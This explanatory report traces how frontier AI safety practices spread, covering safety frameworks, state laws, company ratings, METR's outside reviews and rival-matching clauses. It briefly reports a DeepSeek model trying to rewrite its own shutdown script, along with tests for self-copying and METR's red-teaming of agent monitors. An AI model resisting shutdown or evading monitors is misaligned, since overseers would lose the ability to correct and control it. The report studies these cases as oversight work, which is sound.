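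An American idea may still have reached DeepSeek through Shanghai or Brussels. That would fit the suggestion that Chinese companies form a second core, which takes in ideas from abroad through a few organisations and then adapts them. But pressure at home is an equally good explanation. In September the government standards committee TC260 had issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns of AI that improves itself beyond human control, and in October the government proposed export controls on AI that helps with hacking. About a week before DeepSeek published, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters. A week is probably too short to write a policy and set up a committee, but the report may have affected when DeepSeek announced them.

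### From company policy to legal duty

Laws came after most of the adoptions. The European Union published its Code of Practice in July 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law that September and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with such a law.

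All twelve companies on METR's list had published their frameworks by March 2025, so none was complying with any of these rules at the time. But they may have expected the rules, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and experts were already drafting the Code when seven companies published in early 2025. A company that expected to need a framework within a year or two had less reason to break its Seoul promise.

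The influence of company frameworks on laws is easier to demonstrate. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. METR matched the frameworks' common components with clauses in the EU's Code of Practice and in California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had passed. The laws then spread between governments. Zhang and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act as nearly identical in text to SB 53, but with higher maximum fines for repeated violations ($3 million rather than $1 million).

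SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework only if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This excludes a company like Magic or a university group. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for companies with the most powerful models to show that they meet their binding obligations under the AI Act.

The law also leaves much of the content to the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and protections and does not have to copy the strictest parts of Anthropic's framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

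It is unclear whether the laws have led many more companies to adopt frameworks. GovAI still counted twelve frameworks in early 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, although its count may leave out documents that companies wrote only to comply. Mistral, the leading European developer, had no framework on METR's list despite the Code, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). So far the laws seem to have had more effect on companies that already had frameworks, because a company can't lawfully abandon a document that the state requires.

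Some of those companies have responded by keeping two frameworks, one for legal compliance and one voluntary. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, which left it free to revise its voluntary policy in February 2026. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI did the same in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's arrangement, or its lawyers may have seen the same advantage independently.

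Leading developers can also influence others through the law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November the state set out its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a practice that OpenAI favours becomes law, its large competitors will have to adopt it even if they would not have chosen to.

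## Whether companies outside the core adopt the substance or only the document

A company can publish a safety framework without changing how it tests or releases its models. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this kind of gap between policy and practice decoupling. They argued that organisations adopt the policies and departments that society expects of them because this brings legitimacy and resources. When such a policy interferes with everyday work, an organisation may officially keep it, carry on working as before, and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference.

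Decoupling matters because many of the pressures that might spread safety practices depend on what outsiders can see, and recruits, customers and journalists can read a framework but can't watch the tests. Penalties are also rare, since most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). If leading developers do the work their documents describe and other companies copy only the documents, a count of published frameworks overstates how far the practices have spread.

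### Pledges to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for published evidence that 16 companies had kept the pledges they made from 2023 onwards. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts test its models. A company got a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

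The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 67%. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
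| July 2024 | Apple | 13% |

Earlier signers scored higher, but six of the seven earliest are Forum members. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, below the average for the September signers. High scores therefore track Forum membership more closely than signing date, although Inflection is only one company. Apple had about five months to act before the cut-off, while the others had more than 15.

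Some points were easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them only because they didn't make models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all belonged to the same government consortium. Without these five indicators, the Forum's members average 69% and the other companies 31%, a wider gap than in the published scores.

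The gap also varies a great deal between indicators:

| Indicator | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 6 | 10 |
| Reports inappropriate uses | 6 | 9 |
| Has outside experts try to make its models misbehave | 4 | 4 |
| Has its own staff do so | 6 | 1 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| Tests for every kind of risk named in the pledge | 2 | 0 |

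All 16 companies reported what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces. None of the ten companies outside the Forum received the point for reporting safety evaluations. These companies seem to have kept the parts of the pledge that help sell a product and neglected the parts that could reveal problems with it.

Companies inside and outside the Forum scored poorly on showing that they protect their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score was 17%, or 23% if Palantir gets the full marks shown in the study's tables but not in its text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 67% each, and Meta scored zero.

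Companies sometimes counted an existing programme as keeping the pledge. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but it didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave the company no point. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

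The most detailed scores for frontier safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it assessed the twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, group the criteria into four dimensions of equal weight:

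- **Identification:** how the company looks for risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it will accept, and how it measures whether a model exceeds that level.
- **Treatment:** which protections it will use, and how it checks that they work.
- **Governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the results.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

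| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
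| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best peer on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |
| Gap between the last two rows | 36 points | 55 points | 33 points | 22 points | 31 points |

All the scores are low, partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. The differences between companies are more informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 29%, and the nine companies that published frameworks later average 16%. Those nine had 70% of the components that METR found in the three leaders' frameworks. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the outline of a framework seems to have spread better than the detailed commitments.

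The row for the best peer shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve made on each criterion. The gap between this score and the median is largest for governance. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so AI companies don't need to invent them. Yet only Anthropic gives any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that weak governance may reflect a failure to adopt existing practices, whereas weak risk analysis may persist because nobody has yet developed good methods. A risk officer who can delay a release also takes some control away from a company, so companies may be less willing to copy the position than a list of dangerous abilities.

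Leading developers did not consistently do better on governance. Of the five companies Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier, three (Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) score below the median. G42 scores higher than OpenAI. It has a management committee for AI risk and promises a yearly external audit. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the high score deserves some caution, but Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Naver also score higher than Google DeepMind.

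Companies outside those five have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Nvidia, for example, scores highest on making awareness of risk part of everyday work, and promises regular safety drills. Leading developers might learn from such commitments. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company with weaker models may face less pressure to carry out its commitments, and so find it easier to publish an ambitious document.

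Some companies score low because their frameworks address different risks, not because they copied the document without the substance. METR notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks specific to particular fields rather than only catastrophic risks. Cohere says it leaves out self-replicating AI because it considers research on that danger immature.

xAI is the clearest case of a company adopting the document without the substance. In its draft framework, it committed to sharing its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded thresholds in the draft, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version a month later. Yet xAI is tied for the top score, 75%, on the criterion for promising to disclose risks to the public.

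### Ratings from 2026

Newer ratings cover more than frameworks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also sent each company a questionnaire. The table gives each company's overall score (an A is 4 and an F is 0) and its grades in three of the six domains.

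| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Current harms | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C- | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
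| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The gap between the three leaders and the rest is especially large for risk assessment, which covers tests companies have carried out rather than those they have promised. Earlier editions give little sign that the gap is closing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that the top performers had widened their lead. Between that edition and the one in July, Meta's overall grade rose, Alibaba's stayed the same, and the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. But OpenAI's grade also fell, and the July edition added two indicators.

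Other ratings measure how models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) reported that leading models differ greatly in safety when they act as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst. This evidence doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish about its tests.

### Less need or weak influence

Companies outside the core might do less because their models are less dangerous. The wording of the White House pledge supports this explanation for some of them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. If Inflection never built such a model, much of the pledge never applied to it, and its score of 37% doesn't show that it broke a promise. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signers largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to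 protect.

Needing safety practices less is a poor explanation for low scores among companies with highly capable models. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, and three of them, Meta, Z.ai and xAI, were also among the top six on Artificial Analysis's index in July. Yet the institute's experts had just given xAI an F, Z.ai a D- and Meta a D+. On SaferAI's criteria, xAI had the weakest risk treatment of all twelve companies, although Stelling and colleagues placed it among the five at the frontier. The explanation may also become less convincing over time, because CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think China's use of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States.

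Leading developers may also have too little influence on other companies to change what they do. The six Forum members, which have ties to one another, average 24% on SaferAI's criteria, while the six other companies average 14%. This difference would fit weak influence outside the Forum, but the members' size and the Forum's entry requirements could also explain it.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic are both at the centre of the network and have had contact through the Forum since 2023, yet their commitments still differ, with Google DeepMind scoring 12% on governance and Anthropic 49%. Such differences among the leaders are harder to explain if close ties spread the substance of a practice.

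### Not doing and not telling

Companies outside the core may do more than they publish. Suppose a company carries out a share *d* of the practices on a list and publishes evidence for a share *t* of those. It also claims to carry out a share *f* of the practices that it doesn't. Its score is then

score = *dt* + (1 − *d*)*f*

Three very different companies can get the same score:

| Company | Practices it carries out (*d*) | Share of those it documents (*t*) | Share of the rest it claims (*f*) | Score |
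|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Secretive | 80% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Decoupled | 20% | 100% | 25% | 40% |

A longer list of practices would not help, because a researcher would still see only the score, not the three quantities behind it. Differences in disclosure alone could explain the whole gap in the White House scores. If the Forum's members documented everything they did, and the other ten companies did just as much but documented only 55% of it, the averages would still be 74% and 41%.

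Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, but most of the commitments didn't require companies to do so. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they may underrate a company that does careful work without describing it and overrate one that makes promises it doesn't keep. The Future of Life Institute used more sources, but it acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true.

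Some evidence suggests that disclosure affects the ratings. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the first five places in its index. Answering gives the experts more evidence, and they also grade companies on whether they answer. When xAI did not answer this year, it fell from fourth place to seventh. But companies with good practices also have more reason to answer.

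The grades for current harms are a better test because they partly reflect how models perform in outside evaluations. Z.ai and Alibaba each got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, close to the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received and better than Meta's D-. These two companies may therefore do more safety work than they report. But the current harms grades also cover serious incidents and military use, so they don't measure model safety alone. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low grades of Mistral, which got an F in both domains, and xAI, which got a D- for risk assessment and an F for current harms.

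Secrecy also doesn't explain why companies outside the Forum were so selective about what they disclosed. They described their models' abilities as readily as the Forum's members did, and the information they left out was mainly about safety tests. They may have run tests and kept the results private, as DeepSeek reportedly did, or they may have had nothing to report.

An outside auditor with access to a company's staff and records could tell whether it practices what its safety framework describes, but few frameworks provide for one. In the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic committed to a review roughly once a year, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives the state a reason to check what the company actually does. But many of the commitments in these frameworks are so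 vague that it may be hard to prove a company has broken them.

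## Safety practices that reached leading developers from outside

Leading developers also adopt practices that others devised, as Anthropic did when it built its framework on an idea from METR. To trace this influence, we need to distinguish inventing a practice, which means working out what it consists of, from endorsing it, which a leading developer does by publicly adopting it.

These two roles suggest that safety practices spread in two steps: a leading developer endorses a practice that outsiders invented, and other companies then follow the developer. If so, Amodei's claim that leaders pull others upward could be true even if the leaders invented none of the practices.

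### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone releasing an AI model publish a model card, a one- or two-page document describing the model's limits, intended uses, test results and any ethical concerns. They wanted results reported separately for groups such as women and men, or older and younger people, because an average can hide poor performance for one group. They wrote sample cards for a model that detects smiles and another that detects toxic comments.

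Eight of the nine authors had Google addresses, so this practice started inside one of the industry's largest companies, but outsiders had exposed the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and then showed with other researchers that such systems made more errors on some groups than others. Mitchell's team also drew on the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components and on a reporting standard from medicine.

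In March 2023, OpenAI attached a "system card" to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing Mitchell and colleagues' paper and a 2022 post in which Meta described its own system cards. Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so this looks more like influence within the core than from the periphery.

OpenAI kept the idea of a standard disclosure and extended it to other risks. Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to show whom a model served badly, whereas GPT-4's card also covers illicit advice and abilities that people could use for harm. The practice crossed from AI ethics research to AI safety research, two fields with largely separate networks of authors.

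### Outside tests for dangerous abilities

OpenAI has invited outsiders to look for flaws in its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For GPT-4, they included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions but didn't let it train them further. Further training might have revealed abilities that ordinary use did not. Mezha.Media reported that ARC never had access to the final version.

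ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude and published an account of both sets of tests that March. ARC's Beth Barnes described the organisation as a third-party evaluator working with both companies. OpenAI already had a programme for outside testing, and ARC added a new danger to test for, so both contributed to the result.

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) set out the general case for such tests, which is that a developer can unintentionally give a model dangerous abilities, such as skill in weapons design. The practice came before the theory, so it would be wrong to date the practice from this paper.

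If other companies had followed OpenAI and Anthropic in cooperating with METR, it should have gained more partners. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12, all of which covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

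METR is only one evaluator, and half of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied had outside experts probe their models. Those companies had promised the White House they would do so, so it is hard to attribute the practice to the example of OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR, an outside group, had helped establish pre-release testing at two leading companies. By January 2025, it was pressing for something broader, arguing that such testing is not an adequate way to manage models' risks because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

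### Safety cases

Companies in other industries, such as nuclear power and offshore oil, have long had to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It is broader than a test, which shows how a system behaved on one occasion, because the company has to explain why all the evidence together justifies using the system.

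The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, promoted safety cases for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended them for voluntary and legal regulation. It argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases based on their safety frameworks, but that writing them for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

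By March 2026, leading developers' safety policies had begun to feature safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section then lists ways the argument could be wrong. A careful writer might arrive at this layout independently, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic took the idea from other industries.

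Safety cases are still the clearest example here of a practice from far outside the core, since they came from nuclear and offshore engineers who had little to do with AI developers. But the idea reached those developers through a government institute with close ties to them, and some of it may have been lost in the process. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, written by researchers who know the older tradition of safety assurance, argues for rethinking how AI researchers have built safety cases so far.

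### Outside reviews of risk reports

A developer that writes its own argument for safety has an interest in concluding that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, as practice for requirements that its safety policy might later impose. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions planned for the public version.

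Anthropic may not have been the first to accept this kind of scrutiny. METR's *Updates* shows that five days earlier METR had published a summary of its advice on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss (a pair of models that anyone can download), along with OpenAI's response.

METR later reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports and made substantial criticisms. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. Its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

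In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not accept the evidence, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone.

In both cases METR wrote a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This is some of the best evidence that outsiders influence leading developers, because METR's objections and Anthropic's revisions concern the same document. It is much more specific than evidence that two companies adopted similar policies a few months apart.

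Anthropic also influenced the reviews, since it decided what METR could see and had rights over what METR published. The terms differed between three exercises in autumn 2026:

| Exercise | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's summary |
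| Review of the misalignment section (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact the review or veto it |
| Assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (November) | Extensive non-public data, including a private version of the risk report | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The September terms come from METR (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that in October Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact. They made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

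METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

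A developer that endorses outside review can still decide how thorough that review will be. In August, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the new risk report but had not.

### Companies that followed METR

Outside review has spread beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, though mostly because METR took it to other companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, set the aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. The following February, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's earlier reviews may have made the other three more willing to take part, but METR, an outsider, organised the pilot.

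The same problem arises with more adversarial reviews. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. This order fits the two-step account, since the OpenAI report came seven months after the Anthropic one. But METR was involved both times, so OpenAI may have been responding to METR rather than to Anthropic's example.

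### Whether METR is peripheral

METR is outside the companies but not on the periphery of the network. METR's founder, Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

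Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. However, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess, but this rule doesn't cover friendships. The ties that worry Gyges may weaken METR's oversight, but they also make it easier for its ideas to reach companies.

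The nine-developer network shows how hard it is to classify such an organisation. Suppose an evaluator has ties to A, B and C but to none of the six smaller developers. Borgatti and Everett's recommended test gives a correlation of 1.00 whether the evaluator is placed in the core or the periphery. Their original pattern gives a higher correlation with the evaluator in the periphery (0.56) than in the core (0.43), because the evaluator has no ties to the smaller developers. METR's influence on Anthropic could therefore reasonably be counted as either inward influence or influence within the core, depending on the definition used.

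### Proposals that nobody adopted

None of these histories fits the two-step account neatly. Google staff invented model cards, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted ARC's tests at about the same time, and METR recruited companies directly. Safety cases fit the first step best, but their promoters addressed the whole industry, so a company could have adopted them without following another company.

The choice of examples is also biased. Leading developers use all four practices today, and few people remember the proposals that no leading developer took up. Suppose outsiders propose 100 practices and leading developers endorse ten, of which six become common. If nine of the other 90 also become common, the success rate is 60% with an endorsement and 10% without one. If 54 of the other 90 do, the rate is 60% either way, and endorsement makes no difference. The six endorsed successes would have the same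 histories in both cases, so tracing their origins can't show whether endorsement matters.

Even if the gap between 60% and 10% were real, it would not show that a developer's endorsement makes a practice spread, because developers may endorse practices that would have spread anyway, such as inexpensive ones.

Model cards show that a practice can spread widely without depending on companies to copy a leading developer. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face offers a tool for writing cards, a guidebook and a course, and Mitchell later moved there from Google. Adding a detailed card was moderately associated with more downloads, so people who shared models had their own reason to write one.

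The platform filled the role that the two-step account gives to a leading developer, with a similar weakness. Like the companies that copied the outline of a safety framework, many people adopted the format but left out the parts most likely to reveal a problem. The sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they most often left empty.

### A proposal from July 2026

One way to avoid this bias is to follow a proposal before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A good candidate is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), in which Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles for research that supports claims about safety. Among other things, researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, and have an independent team try to break any major result. The duties are light for exploratory work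 and heaviest for research that a company uses to justify releasing a model.

In a preliminary look at current habits, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also strict, because a paper can't cite a replication done after its publication, although it could cite an outside audit or attack on its methods.

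Four of the ten papers reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under deliberate attack. These were the three papers on safety testing and the one on robustness, where attacking a model is the point of the research. None of the six papers on training from human preferences or on interpretability reported this. Even among safety researchers, a useful practice may stay within the specialism where it is most needed.

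Navaie expects voluntary adoption to fail because a company that follows the code on its own has to pay for extra documentation and hostile checks, while its competitors don't. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe much the same dilemma in their model of a development race.

He suggests three ways around this problem, and none relies on a leading developer's example:

- **Conferences and journals** could refuse papers that make important safety claims without the required evidence.
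- **Funders** could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results.
- **Regulators and public buyers** could write similar requirements into codes of practice and contracts.

Conferences would be the easiest place to start, but they have limited power over the largest companies, which publish much of their safety work in their own reports. A company could follow the code in its conference papers without changing its risk reports. Funders have a similar difficulty, since an outside team can't easily refute a result that depends on a confidential model.

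According to the two-step account, the code will remain a proposal until a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI adopts it. If conferences or funders impose it first and the companies comply later, the companies' endorsement will not have been necessary.

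## How weaker commitments and matching promises spread

A leading developer's example could make other companies less careful as well as more so. If a company known for a strict promise gives it up, its competitors may feel free to give up theirs. Some frontier safety frameworks describe when this may happen, in clauses that tie a developer's protections to those of its rivals.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

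METR recommended a clause of this kind when it proposed safety frameworks in September 2023, because it feared that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Under the clause, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a developer could keep building more powerful models if it thought the risks from other companies were unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

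Anthropic's first framework, from the same month, had a narrower exception. GovAI traces that exception through later versions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own clauses in early 2025.

| Date | Developer | What rivals would have to do | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A "clearly bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
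| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections | May lower its own protections, while urging the US government to act |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | May not adopt some of the measures itself |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, after saying so publicly |
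| February 2026 | Anthropic | All rivals with similarly powerful models can show that they are safe | Must match or exceed their protections, with delays if necessary |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | One rival introduces a better protection that Anthropic could afford | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have copied the idea from Anthropic, or all three may have taken it from METR. Either way, they left out METR's most demanding condition, which was that a developer using the clause admit that its work had become unsafe. OpenAI's version requires the company to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, so it would reassure the public while announcing the adjustment.

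One careless company is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay its models until it matches its rivals applies only if all of them are careful. In terms of threshold models, a weaker commitment can spread from one company's example, but the promised delay requires every rival to set the example. Suppose each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards. There would be a 59% chance that all five have them and a 41% chance that at least one doesn't. With ten rivals, the chances would be 35% and 65%.

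The two kinds of clause also differ in how much a company has to know about its rivals. Anthropic concedes in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will often lack the information to tell whether its matching promises apply. A company can easily notice when a rival releases a model without safeguards, but it is harder to confirm from outside that a rival's safeguards are strong, since much of the evidence is confidential.

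### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies required stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities, and the company had implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't provide those protections in time. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

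The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests. For models that could greatly speed up research in sensitive fields, it recommends that the industry protect model weights against theft by governments. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development, and outside review of its findings at that level, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

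Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. It added a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

Under a third promise, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, it would delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that the model posed no uncontained risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. This is the only one of the three promises that doesn't depend on what a rival does first. Two developers that promise only to match each other will keep strong protections if both already have them, but if both have weak ones, they can keep their promises forever without improving. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong future protections and allowed reductions, while the new one starts lower and adds protections if others do.

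Google DeepMind described some of its protections as recommendations for the industry in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. Anthropic may have been following a competitor when it divided its policy in this way, although Karnofsky attributes the change to problems within the company.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He thought the old policy would soon require protections against attacks by governments, and that Anthropic could provide them only by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years.

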